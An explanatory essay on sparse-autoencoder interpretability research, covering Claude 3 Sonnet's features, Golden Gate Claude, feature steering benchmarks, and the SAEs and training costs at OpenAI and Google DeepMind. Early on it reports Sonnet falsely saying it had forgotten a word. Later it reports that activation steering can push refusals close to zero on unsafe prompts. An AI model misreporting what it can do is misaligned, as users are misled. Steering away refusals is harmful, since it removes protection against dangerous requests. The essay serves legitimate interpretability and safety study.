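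Changing these features changed Sonnet's behaviour. In one test, a user asked Sonnet to forget a word. A transformer can't do that while the word is still in the conversation, but Sonnet replied that it had forgotten it. A feature for inner conflict and dilemmas was active just before the reply. When the researchers set this feature to twice its maximum, Sonnet repeated the word and explained that it could not really forget information. A feature for openness and honesty had the same effect.

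Templeton and colleagues warn at length against reading too much into such features. Sonnet was trained on many stories about liars, so it would be expected to have an internal representation of lying, and the presence of one does not mean that the model is lying. The researchers also write that the paper does not show that any of these features is useful for safety, only that many of them plausibly could be.

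### What the dictionaries missed

Sonnet can list all the boroughs of London and name dozens of streets in many of them, but in the largest dictionary the researchers found features for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs. For each borough, they gave Sonnet its name and took the five most active features on the last token. A person then judged from automatically generated descriptions whether any of the five was specifically about that borough.

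Whether a concept had a feature depended mostly on how often people write about it. The team tested between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four groups: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods. Common elements nearly always had a feature and rare ones usually didn't. Larger dictionaries covered rarer concepts, and the relationship was surprisingly regular. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency in the text was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. With 12 million live features, that frequency is about once in every 12 million tokens.

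A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would then need a dictionary with about a billion live features, more than 80 times as many as the team had. If the autoencoder has to see each concept a fixed number of times to learn it, the training data must grow in the same proportion. Compute depends on the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so it would rise by a factor of 80 times 80, or more than 6,000. This is a rough extrapolation, and more efficient methods could invalidate it, but it suggests that finding rare knowledge this way would take a very large amount of compute. Rare knowledge, such as how to make a nerve agent, may also be what a safety researcher most wants to find.

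A dictionary can represent a concept without having a single feature for it. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would together pick out New York City. The larger dictionaries also showed feature splitting. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest.

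Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature in Sonnet. They estimated that finding them all, in every layer, would take much more compute than training Sonnet had, which would make a complete dictionary impractical even for Anthropic with the methods of 2024. They concluded that the field needed far more efficient algorithms. Bricken and colleagues had already worried about this scaling problem in 2023, based on a one-layer model.

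### What Anthropic withheld

The paper leaves out Sonnet's size and the units on some plots, and it uses a simplified tokenizer in its text examples. Templeton and colleagues give safety and competition as the reasons. They took the text examples that illustrate each feature from public datasets, the Pile and Common Crawl, rather than from Anthropic's training data.

Readers who can check the equations and reasoning still can't work out how much compute the training took. The largest autoencoder has two lists of D numbers for each feature, where D is the width of Sonnet's residual stream. That makes about 67 billion parameters for every thousand in D, but nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the total without knowing D.

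Without knowing Sonnet's size, it is also harder to tell whether an open-weight model would have done as well. One probably would have if Sonnet was about the size of the largest Llama 2, but no open-weight model could have replaced Sonnet if it was many times larger. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) says only that Sonnet is several orders of magnitude larger than the one-layer transformer, which would be true in either case.

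### Who did what

The paper ends with a long contributions statement, much of which describes infrastructure. Adly Templeton split the autoencoder across several accelerator cards so it could train on all of them at once. Templeton and Tom Conerly expanded the system that collects activations. Jonathan Marcus, with help from Conerly, built the software that shuffles them and the core of a framework that ran many interdependent jobs on Anthropic's cluster. Andy Jones extended the tools for recording Sonnet's activations and putting altered ones back. Others built interfaces for browsing features, steering with them and finding images that activate them. The paper's two listed core contributors, Templeton and Conerly, are credited mainly for infrastructure and training rather than for findings about particular features.

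Anthropic's June 2024 engineering post explains why shuffling the data took so much effort. An autoencoder that trains on activations in their original order can learn patterns that come only from that order, so the team has to shuffle them thoroughly. This was easy while all the data fit on one graphics processor. By the time of the one-layer paper, Anthropic had 100 terabytes of activations, or 100 billion vectors of about a kilobyte each. (The paper reports training on 8 billion.) The team's first method for data on this scale split the output among many jobs, each of which read the entire dataset to pick out its share. This took hours at first and later days.

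In the method that replaced it, each job reads only its own slice of the data, shuffles it, and splits it into, say, 100 files. The first files from all the jobs make up the first hundredth of the final order, the second files make up the next hundredth, and so on. The team then shuffles each hundredth, and can repeat the process if a hundredth is too big for one machine's memory. With 100 gigabytes of memory per job, two passes can shuffle 10 terabytes and three can shuffle a petabyte.

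Displaying the features posed a similar problem. For each of several million features, the team wanted to find, in 100 million tokens of text, the passages that activated it most and a random selection of others. They again divided the text and the features among many jobs, then reorganised the stored activations so that each job could read only the part it needed.

None of this is specific to Claude, since anyone training an autoencoder of this size on any model would have needed similar tools. Only the parts that collect and alter activations touch Sonnet directly. Anthropic says that large-scale shuffling is not a new problem, and the team adapted its solution from another company's blog post. Anthropic's post is a recruitment advertisement, so the company had reason to stress how badly the team needed engineers, but the paper's list of contributions, which was not written to recruit,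 gives the same impression.

The team was also large for its field. In April, Anthropic counted 17 people on it and estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability worldwide. Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of the smaller group's 2023 paper, had since joined Anthropic and co-wrote the Sonnet paper. He tested whether the method would work on Sonnet's residual stream, the part of the network he had mainly studied before, and ran the analysis of missing concepts. Anthropic's advantage therefore included experience from the outside team as well as a larger headcount.

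The acknowledgements credit many more people on the teams that trained Sonnet and the team that supported the cluster. Anthropic compared the increase in scale to going from a backyard bottle rocket to a Saturn V.

### Casper's criticism

On 5 May, Stephen Casper, the first author of the paper on black-box audits, had published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders. He thought it would probably include examples that look convincing to a reader (99%), edits to the model's behaviour that the method happens to make easy (95%), and a hand-picked demonstration of some useful kind of task (80%). The other seven predictions were harder tests, each given between 5% and 25%. They included finding and fixing a harmful behaviour, using the features to spot unusual inputs, and adapting the model more effectively than a standard fine-tuning method.

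On the day the paper came out, he judged that it had met the first three of his ten predictions and none of the rest. He called the experiments brilliant but wrote that the paper had fallen short of his expectations, and gave it a score of −0.74. That score is a weak basis for calling the paper a disappointment. His ten probabilities add up to 3.74, so the paper fell short by about three quarters of one prediction, and every prediction went the way he had thought more likely.

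Casper's argument is better than his score. Anthropic justified the research by its value for safety. Casper held that a tool has practical value only if it does some job better than the alternatives, and engineers could already change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning, editing the weights directly or steering without a dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found features first and then showed what those features could do. Casper thought a fairer test would fix a list of desired changes in advance and compare methods on it. He also objected to the claim that sparse autoencoders "produce interpretable features for large models", which he thought went well beyond the experimental evidence. He noted that Anthropic didn't submit such work to peer review, and he wondered whether the programme was partly "safety washing", research that makes a company look responsible without making its products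 safer.

The last charge is hard to reconcile with "Scaling Monosemanticity", which states openly that it hasn't shown any feature to be useful for safety and that the researchers have no reliable way to tell whether their training objective captures what they care about. Casper objected more to the publicity around the paper, and he accepted that the researchers had been clear about how much remained to be done. He was right that the paper doesn't show a practical advantage.

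"Scaling Monosemanticity" includes one small comparison between steering with features and steering with directions computed directly from examples. The researchers took seven cases in which steering with a feature had worked. For each, they used the same one or two examples that they had used to find the feature, and computed an alternative direction by subtracting the activations for the negative examples from those for the positive ones. In two cases, gender bias and agreement, the alternative worked about as well. In the other five, which included secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, only the feature changed the output usefully.

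This result favours features, but the test was biased towards them because it used only cases where the feature had already succeeded. The team also judged the results by eye and gave the simpler methods only one or two examples, whereas Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues had averaged many pairs of prompts. Templeton and colleagues concede that with more examples the simpler methods might do as well or better. They think a dictionary is valuable because it reveals concepts that nobody would have thought to look for, such as the inner conflict behind the forgotten word. Training a dictionary also takes a lot of compute only once, and finding another feature afterwards takes a prompt or two.

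Later evidence gives Casper's position some support. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes a benchmark built on an artificial model with 16,000 known features and deliberately made hard for autoencoders. The best autoencoder tested scored 0.88 out of 1 at detecting the features, while logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored 0.97. Logistic regression has the advantage of being told which feature to look for, so the result doesn't affect the argument about unexpected discoveries. It does suggest that a dictionary is not the best detector for a concept someone can already name and label.

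Casper pointed to work that he thought better demonstrated practical value. Marks, Rager and colleagues had trained sparse autoencoders on a Pythia model with 70 million parameters and used the features to remove a gender bias from its judgements. They did this outside a frontier laboratory, on a model anyone could download. One reader of Casper's review argued in Anthropic's defence that independent researchers could run some of the experiments he wanted, but not the one that tested whether the method scales.

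## Golden Gate Claude and steering by feature

Casper complained that nobody had compared features with existing tools. Steering is a good way to make that comparison, because prompting and fine-tuning also aim to change what a model writes. Anthropic's Golden Gate Claude gave the public its first chance to talk to a model steered by feature, and researchers have since repeated and measured the technique on models anyone can download.

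### How clamping works

Templeton and colleagues steered Sonnet by *clamping*, which means holding a feature at a fixed value whatever the text. The bridge feature is number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary, and they label it 34M/31164353. Call it feature k, and let m be the highest value it reached on the autoencoder's training data. To hold it at ten times its maximum, the researchers did the following at every token, in the user's message as well as the reply:

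1. Run Sonnet as usual up to the middle layer and read the residual stream **x**.
2. Encode **x** to get the value of every feature, then decode those values to get the reconstruction **x̂**.
3. Subtract to find the error **e** = **x** − **x̂**, the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to rebuild.
4. Change the value of feature k to 10m, leave all the other values alone, and decode again.
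5. Add **e** to the result and let Sonnet's later layers continue from there.

Without the last step, Sonnet would also lose everything that the autoencoder had missed. With it, most of the terms cancel. The old and new reconstructions differ only in what feature k contributes, so the later layers receive

**x**′ = **x** + (10m − fₖ(**x**)) **d**ₖ

where fₖ(**x**) is the feature's ordinary value and **d**ₖ is its direction. On text that has nothing to do with the bridge, fₖ(**x**) is zero, and clamping simply adds 10m**d**ₖ to the residual stream. That is the activation addition of 2023, with a direction from a dictionary instead of from a pair of prompts. The two methods differ only where the feature is already active. Clamping then makes up the difference to 10m, while adding pushes the total above it.

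Steering with this formula requires only the feature's own weights, although Anthropic trained a dictionary of 34 million features to find it. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) simplifies the method further by multiplying a feature's direction by its maximum activation and a chosen strength in advance, then adding the result without running the autoencoder.

Researchers can also subtract a feature's direction by clamping the feature to a negative value, which the encoder never produces. Templeton and colleagues mostly used values between −10 and 10 times the feature's maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, Sonnet typically broke down and could repeat one token indefinitely. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge.

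### Twenty-four hours in public

Anthropic released a version of this model in the same week as the paper, and anyone using the company's chat website could talk to it by clicking a bridge icon. Anthropic's announcement gives typical replies. The model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when a user asked how to spend ten dollars, and it answered a request for a love story with one about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The announcement doesn't give the value at which Anthropic held the feature.

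In *Golden Gate Claude*, the programmer Simon Willison describes asking the model for pet pelican names. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", and its stated reason was the bird's striking orange colour and beautiful suspension cables. Its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels included wiping away any fog, pouring the chocolate over the "bridge/brick combination" and letting it dry, after which the bridge would stay open to pedestrians.

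These replies are good evidence that the feature affects what Sonnet writes. As with the code-error feature, the researchers had decided what it represented before they changed its value. When they switched it on in conversations where it would normally be off, the bridge appeared in the answers.

Any large push to a model's activations will change its behaviour, so a change in behaviour is weak evidence about a feature's meaning unless the change matches that meaning. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a control for this on refusal, the behaviour of declining a harmful request, which *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had also tried to steer. Steering with a randomly chosen feature brought refusals close to zero on both safe and unsafe prompts, while steering with the feature selected for refusal gave the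 highest refusal rates on unsafe prompts of all the steering methods compared. In the bridge model, the change clearly matched the feature's meaning, since a random push would be unlikely to make a model recommend paying a toll.

Anthropic also called the demonstration "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. The intervention was precise in that it altered one direction at one layer, but its effects were imprecise, as the pretzel recipe showed. The demonstration also did not show that steering is useful. Anthropic stressed that it had not used a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) or fine-tuned the model, but either method might have produced similar behavior. The public had no measurements of what else the change had done to Sonnet.

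### Steering against social bias

Five months later, Anthropic published *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), which examined 29 features related to social bias and political ideology from the dictionary with 34 million features. The researchers varied the strength of each feature from −20 to 20 and gave Sonnet multiple-choice tests. Two tests measured general ability: MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and PubMedQA, which covers medical research. Two others measured bias: BBQ, which covers nine kinds of social bias, and a set of questions about abortion and immigration.

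Steering had relatively little effect on general ability at settings between −5 and 5. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes Sonnet sometimes became unusable. The range was the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers. The post refers to the May paper for its steering method. If the units are the same, the ten-times setting that made Sonnet identify as the bridge was twice the upper limit of that range, and the bridge model was probably worse at other tasks as well as being distracted.

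Within the safe range, some features had the effects expected from their labels. Increasing the strength of a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and a feature for left-wing ideologies lowered it by 47%. A feature for considering multiple perspectives gave the most useful result. At a strength of 5, it lowered the overall BBQ bias score by about 3%, with larger drops for age (17%) and disability (7%), while accuracy on the questions stayed about the same.

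Other effects were harder to predict. A feature that responds to discussions of gender bias raised the gender bias score by 10%, perhaps because it made Sonnet overemphasise gender. It raised the age bias score even more, by 13%, although it doesn't necessarily respond to text about age. The anti-abortion feature changed the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration changed it by only 3.9%. Anthropic calls these off-target effects and explains that researchers label features by the text that activates them, which may not match their effects on the output. The bridge feature's effect did match its label, but that is weak evidence about the other features in the dictionary.

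Anthropic concluded that steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes. It also ran a small comparison between steering and prompting on the abortion and immigration questions. Prompting was about as effective and specific as steering, though Anthropic warns that the experiments were limited.

Owning the model didn't make every measurement in the evaluation easy. The researchers estimated Sonnet's accuracy by sampling ten answers to each question, which made the results noisy, and more samples would have taken too much compute. Reading the probability of each answer directly would have been more precise, but they write that it would have taken significant engineering effort. Someone running an open-weight model gets those probabilities every time the model processes a question.

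### Tests on open-weight models

Off-target effects might be tolerable if steering did something that other methods could not. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does, using the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, a model family that Google released for download. Its SAE features came from Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for those models.

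For each of 500 concepts per dictionary, the steered model answered ten ordinary instructions at 14 different strengths. A language model gave each answer three separate scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c), which is zero if any of them is zero, so an answer that discusses the bridge fluently but ignores the instruction scores zero. The researchers used half of the instructions to choose the best strength and reported the score on the other half.

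| Method | How it changes the model | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Puts an instruction about the concept before the user's request | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Adds a direction trained on labelled examples both to detect and to produce the concept | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Adds the average activation on texts with the concept, minus the average on texts without it | 0.239 |
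| SAE feature | Adds the feature's direction from the dictionary | 0.165 |

Prompting scored highest by a clear margin, and a simple subtraction beat SAE features. The subtraction used 144 labelled examples per concept. Templeton and colleagues had found that features steered better when they used only one or two, but they thought that subtraction might overtake features with more. Four other methods that took a direction from the labelled examples, including a linear probe (a simple trained classifier), scored lower than the SAE features, so having examples was not enough by itself.

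A larger model didn't help the SAE features either. Prompting improved from about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma to almost 1.1 on the larger one, but the SAE scores stayed below 0.2 on both. Sonnet may be much bigger than either, so steering could still improve at some greater size.

A fair objection to this test is that its concepts came from automatically generated labels, many of them about particular words rather than ideas. A feature with a bad label will fail however well it steers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains the low scores. When they chose features by how well each one detected the concept in labelled examples, detection became much better and steering slightly worse. Anthropic, by contrast, built its demonstration on a feature it already knew to be good.

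In November 2025, researchers tried to replicate Golden Gate Claude more closely by making Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's open-weight chat model with 8 billion parameters, obsess over the Eiffel Tower. As far as they knew, nobody had publicly reproduced the original before. They searched a public dictionary of features by keyword and found one clear Eiffel Tower feature at layer 15 of 32. Its highest recorded activation was 4.77.

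Finding a strength that worked was much harder than finding the feature. With the feature added at a strength of 8, the model claimed to be a large metal structure when asked who it was. At 11, it answered the same question with repetitive gibberish. But when asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and mentioned the tower only at 11. The best compromise was about half the typical length of the layer's activations, or roughly twice the feature's recorded maximum. Above that, the model soon stopped mentioning the tower, and its output became ungrammatical.

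They then scored answers to 400 instructions with the same three criteria as AxBench, using a different judge. The steered model averaged 1.03 for including the tower, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. Its average overall score was only 0.44, because a zero on any criterion makes an answer's overall score zero. The unsteered model, with a system prompt telling it to mention the tower every time, scored 1.67.

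Clamping worked better than adding, bringing the tower into more answers without harming the other scores. Wu and colleagues had found the opposite on Gemma. One possible reason is that the feature becomes active by itself once the model starts writing about the tower, and adding then pushes it too far. The researchers also suggested that clamping might overcome other features that suppress the tower, but they didn't test this. Less random word choice and a penalty for repeated words improved fluency. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features in four layers at once was only slightly better than steering one. The features may have been redundant, or the search may have missed the best combination of strengths.

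Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench's labels made it unfair to sparse autoencoders. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and matched each user-assigned tag, such as "baseball", to features that were often active in posts with that tag and seldom active in others. They kept the 50 best matches. On the larger Gemma, features matched to tags from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but prompting still did better.

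This is a real improvement, but it has two limits. Keeping the best matches shows that some features in a dictionary steer well, not that a typical one does. The method also needs labelled examples, which a dictionary was supposed to make unnecessary. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which presents features as tools for developers, likewise finds its steering features by comparing positive examples with negative ones. A researcher who has such examples can also use the simpler methods in AxBench.

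Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model, which makes it less useful in a product. They see more value in using it to check whether researchers have labelled a feature correctly, much as the bridge demonstration confirmed what the bridge feature meant. Their experiments ran within a day on a single server of H100 processors for most of the forums, and on one consumer graphics card for some.

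### What needed Anthropic

Only Anthropic could steer Claude 3 Sonnet or offer the steered version to users of its product. The release let the public interact directly with an interpretability result, but it added no measurements, and the paper had already shown Sonnet identifying as the Golden Gate Bridge.

Forcing one feature can also change what chat models other than Claude talk about. Anyone can now try this on the website Neuronpedia, whose guide *Steering* explains the steps. Users pick an open-weight model, search for a feature by description and set its strength with a slider, and the site shows the normal and steered replies side by side. They can also upload their own directions or send up to 240 steering requests an hour from their own software. By default, the site adds the feature's direction rather than clamping the feature.

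An outsider might still have found this hard to do in May 2024. Gemma Scope came out at the end of that July, so anyone who wanted to steer a capable open-weight model by feature before then would probably have had to train a dictionary first. Activation addition, which needs no dictionary, might well have made Llama 2 bring up the bridge constantly, but it would not have shown that an autoencoder can find such directions by itself.

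Public sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can still be harder to find than public model weights. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares ways of steering several open-weight models but reports no SAE results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, because the researchers found no suitable public autoencoder for it. They had full access to the model and lacked only an autoencoder that another group had done the computing and engineering to build.

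Sonnet still wrote coherently with the bridge feature at ten times its maximum, while Llama usually produced gibberish with the Eiffel Tower feature above about four times its maximum. This difference remains unexplained. Sonnet's size may have made it more robust. Alternatively, the bridge feature's maximum may have been small compared with Sonnet's activations, so that even ten times that value was a relatively small change. Comparing the two interventions would require the length of Sonnet's activations and the feature's maximum in the same units, and outsiders can't measure either without access to the model.

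## Very large sparse autoencoders at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and what such runs cost

The steering experiments on Gemma and Llama used dictionaries that others had already trained. Training a large dictionary costs far more than using one. Two more companies paid for such training in the summer of 2024. OpenAI trained a dictionary for GPT-4, whose weights it keeps private. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, trained hundreds for its open-weight Gemma 2 models and published them all.

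### OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4

On 6 June 2024, sixteen days after Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI announced that it had found 16 million features in GPT-4. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe training the SAE on activations from 40 billion tokens. They took these activations from GPT-4's residual stream five sixths of the way through the network, whereas Anthropic had used the midpoint of Sonnet. They fed GPT-4 text 64 tokens at a time, which they acknowledge may be too short to reveal its most interesting behaviour.

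The penalty that Anthropic used to keep most features off is known as an L1 penalty. Gao and colleagues dropped it. Their SAE calculates a value for every feature, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, an operation called TopK:

**z** = TopK(E(**x** − **b**))

**x̂** = V**z** + **b**

L = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖²

Here E is the encoder's matrix, each column of V is the direction of one feature, and **b** is a constant list of numbers. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey proposed this kind of autoencoder in 2013.

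TopK removes the L1 penalty, which causes shrinkage, a problem that Templeton and colleagues had not managed to fix. Suppose that only one feature is active, that its direction has length 1 and that its correct value is a. With an L1 penalty, the best value of f is the one that minimises (a − f)² + λf, which is f = a − λ/2. If a is 10 and λ is 5, the feature's value is 7.5. Without the penalty, the best value is a. TopK also lets researchers set the number of active features directly, instead of trying different values of λ and seeing how many features stay active.

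Gao and colleagues checked this by taking trained SAEs, fixing which features were active on each token, and searching for the values that best reconstructed the model's activations. These values were on average higher than the ones the SAE produced in SAEs trained with the L1 penalty, but not in TopK SAEs. Correcting the values closed only part of the gap between the two designs, so TopK must have some other advantage. A drawback of TopK is that it uses exactly k features for every token, however simple or complicated the text is.

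The second improvement reduced the number of dead features. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died in some of the team's tests. The researchers started each feature with the same direction for detecting and for writing back, and they added a small term to the loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed. This term increased compute by only about 10%. In the SAE with 16 million features, 7% were dead, leaving about 15 million live. Anthropic's dictionary was twice as large but had only 12 million live features by the same definition.

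These improvements didn't depend on GPT-4. The team tested most of them on the open-weight GPT-2 small. It ran a version of one comparison on GPT-4 but was less confident in that version. So a university group could have discovered that TopK works better. Gao and colleagues later published the paper at ICLR 2025, an academic conference, so it went through the outside review that Casper had found missing at Anthropic.

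### How much of GPT-4 the features capture

Gao and colleagues studied how large an SAE has to be, and how long it has to train, before its error stops falling. For GPT-4, the number of training tokens needed grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of features. The compute per token grows in proportion to n, so total compute grows as n^1.65. Doubling the number of features therefore takes about three times the compute, and increasing it tenfold takes about 45 times. Even at OpenAI, they didn't have enough compute to train their largest SAE until its error stopped falling.

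They also fitted a formula for the error of a fully trained SAE with n features, of which k are active at once:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β₁ ln k + β₂ ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

For GPT-4, α = −0.50, β₁ = 0.26, β₂ = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. An SAE that always output the average activation would have an error of 1. With 32 active features, the formula gives an error of about 0.36 for a million features and 0.30 for 16 million. The second term, which doesn't depend on n, is about 0.20, so on this fit, about a fifth of the variation in GPT-4's activations would remain unexplained however large the dictionary became. The researchers hadn't expected this limit. It may exist because some of the activity is noise, or has a structure that a sum of a few directions can't represent.

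A small reconstruction error can still matter if it affects something the model needs, so Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the model predicted text. On a common measure, which compares the resulting damage with the damage from setting all the activations to zero, the SAE preserved 98.2% of performance. However, even a poor SAE scores well on this measure, because setting the whole residual stream to zero wrecks the model. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model that predicted text as well as GPT-4 did with the reconstructed activations. They found that it would take 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

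Many of the features were also hard to interpret. A large fraction of the randomly chosen text examples that activated a feature did not fit a single meaning, particularly in GPT-4. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) suggests that a full map of a frontier model might need billions or trillions of features. This is consistent with experiments on smaller relatives of GPT-4. With the number of active features held constant, larger models needed larger SAEs to reach the same error, and adding features reduced the error more slowly.

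OpenAI released its code, a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, and a website for browsing the text that activates the GPT-4 features. It did not release the GPT-4 SAE, which would have been of little use to outsiders because they can't get the activations it takes as input. They can read OpenAI's examples and judge whether a feature looks sensible, but they can't check the findings about GPT-4 by trying the feature on their own text or steering with it.

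### Google DeepMind's dictionaries for Gemma

Two months later, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Gemma Scope* that the high cost of training a comprehensive set of SAEs had limited research outside industry, and that SAEs trained on proprietary models were difficult for others to build on. Google DeepMind therefore trained a set once, on models that anyone could run, and released it for everyone to use.

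Google DeepMind trained SAEs at three places in every layer: the attention head output, the MLP output, and the residual stream. The two smaller Gemma 2 models have 26 and 42 layers, so two dictionary sizes for each place make 408 SAEs. With a few extra sets, the collection has over 2,000 when each sparsity level is counted separately. Anthropic and OpenAI had each concentrated on a single layer. Covering every layer helps researchers trace a computation from one layer to the next.

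Their SAEs use a third way of keeping features off, called JumpReLU. Each feature has its own threshold θ. If the feature's value is above θ, it stays as it is; otherwise it becomes zero. The loss is

L = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ‖**f**‖₀

where ‖**f**‖₀ is the number of active features. Because the penalty depends on how many features are active and not on how strongly, it doesn't shrink their values. Unlike TopK, JumpReLU also allows a complicated token to have more active features than a simple one.

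In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a successor to Gemma Scope for the Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the tools, and the company's announcement of the same name (Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the amount of data involved.

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered at every layer | Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters | Gemma 3 with 270 million and 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters |
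| Partial coverage | Three layers of the 27-billion model, and three of the 9-billion chat model | None of the five sizes; the chat versions have full sets too |
| Main tools | SAEs | SAEs and transcoders, which imitate what an MLP computes |
| Largest dictionary | About 1 million features | About 1 million features |
| Data stored | About 20 pebibytes (22 petabytes) | About 110 petabytes |
| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |

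The second release also includes tools that span several layers. The basic compute they need grows with the square of the number of layers, and the team trained versions covering a whole model only for the two smallest Gemmas. To reduce the compute, it used a version of the software Leo Gao had written at OpenAI for sparse calculations.

Lieberum and colleagues report that the first Gemma Scope used more than 20% of the compute OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, its largest model of 2020. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. At the usual estimate of six FLOP (single arithmetic operations) per parameter per token, its training took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, 20% of which is about 6.3 × 10²² FLOP.

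Most of the expense came from the number of SAEs. Training an SAE with 131,000 features on a batch of 4,096 tokens took 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, an older generation of Google's processors. At that speed, training on eight billion tokens takes about 24 hours. A university could afford one such run, but not hundreds or thousands.

The activation data was also hard to store and read. Activations from one place in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model took up about 100 tebibytes for eight billion tokens, and a single training job had to read more than a gibibyte per second from disk to keep its processors busy. Even so, storing the data for 10 to 100 days typically cost less than a tenth as much as running Gemma again to regenerate it. The DeepMind team shuffled activations only within groups of about a million, while Anthropic had put a lot of effort into shuffling. The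 DeepMind team suspected that a perfect shuffle would not have helped much, although it didn't test this systematically. If that's right, some of the engineering that Anthropic described as essential may have been optional.

The teams were fairly small. *Gemma Scope* has ten authors and its successor has six. McDougall, who also co-wrote *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did most of the work on the second release and adapted training software his colleagues had built.

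Google DeepMind paid for the computing, as OpenAI had done, but gave outsiders much more access. They can download Gemma and its SAEs, run both on any text, change the features and publish the results, and the licence on the SAEs allows nearly any use. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used this access to check the benchmarks researchers use to compare SAEs, which nobody outside OpenAI could do with its GPT-4 SAE. He ran each benchmark five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random numbers. Scores varied by 0.2% on the steadiest benchmark but by 23% on one setting of another, so a researcher could easily mistake chance for an improvement.

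There are limits to what the Gemma releases can replace. The largest Gemma 3 has 27 billion parameters and was never among the most capable models, so studying it can't settle questions about abilities that only frontier models have. Google DeepMind also trained the SAEs on text from the mix it had used to train Gemma, which outsiders don't have, although public text would probably do for most purposes. The value of the releases also depends on how useful SAEs are. By the second release, Google DeepMind had published its own negative results about SAEs, and McDougall and colleagues write that they were less excited about inventing new kinds of SAE than about applying existing ones to real problems.

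### What one large dictionary costs

A rough calculation gives an estimated price for a single run on the scale of Anthropic's or OpenAI's, based on assumed values rather than figures from either company.

An SAE with F features that reads D numbers per token has 2DF weights. For each token, training takes about six FLOP per weight: two to compute the output and four to work out how to adjust the weights. For T tokens, the total is therefore

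C ≈ 6 × 2DF × T = 12DFT

For Anthropic's largest dictionary, F is 33.6 million. Sonnet's width is secret, so this estimate assumes that D is 8,192, the width of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. It also assumes that T is 10 billion. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. An H100, the Nvidia processor that AI companies commonly used in 2024, can sustain about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second on this kind of work, about 40% of its rated maximum. One H100 would therefore need about 23,000 hours. At two bytes per number, the activations would fill 164 terabytes.

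Rental prices vary by provider and change often, so the table assumes a round $3 per hour for illustration rather than a quoted price. Each $1 increase in the hourly price adds $23,000 to the bill.

| Assumptions | Compute (FLOP) | H100 hours | Cost at $3 an hour | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 8,192 and T = 10 billion | 3.3 × 10²² | 23,000 | $69,000 | 164 terabytes |
| D or T ten times larger | 3.3 × 10²³ | 230,000 | $690,000 | 1.6 petabytes |
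| Both ten times larger | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 million | $6.9 million | 16 petabytes |

A tenfold increase in D is unlikely, since even Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters has a width of only 16,384. An increase in tokens is more plausible. OpenAI used four times as many as the first row assumes, with half as many features, which doubles the estimate to 6.6 × 10²² FLOP if GPT-4 has the same width. However, the formula counts every multiplication, including those for features that are off. Gao and colleagues wrote software that skips most of them, which in theory reduces training compute by up to a factor of six. The full reduction would bring their run down to about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, or roughly $23,000 at the same price.

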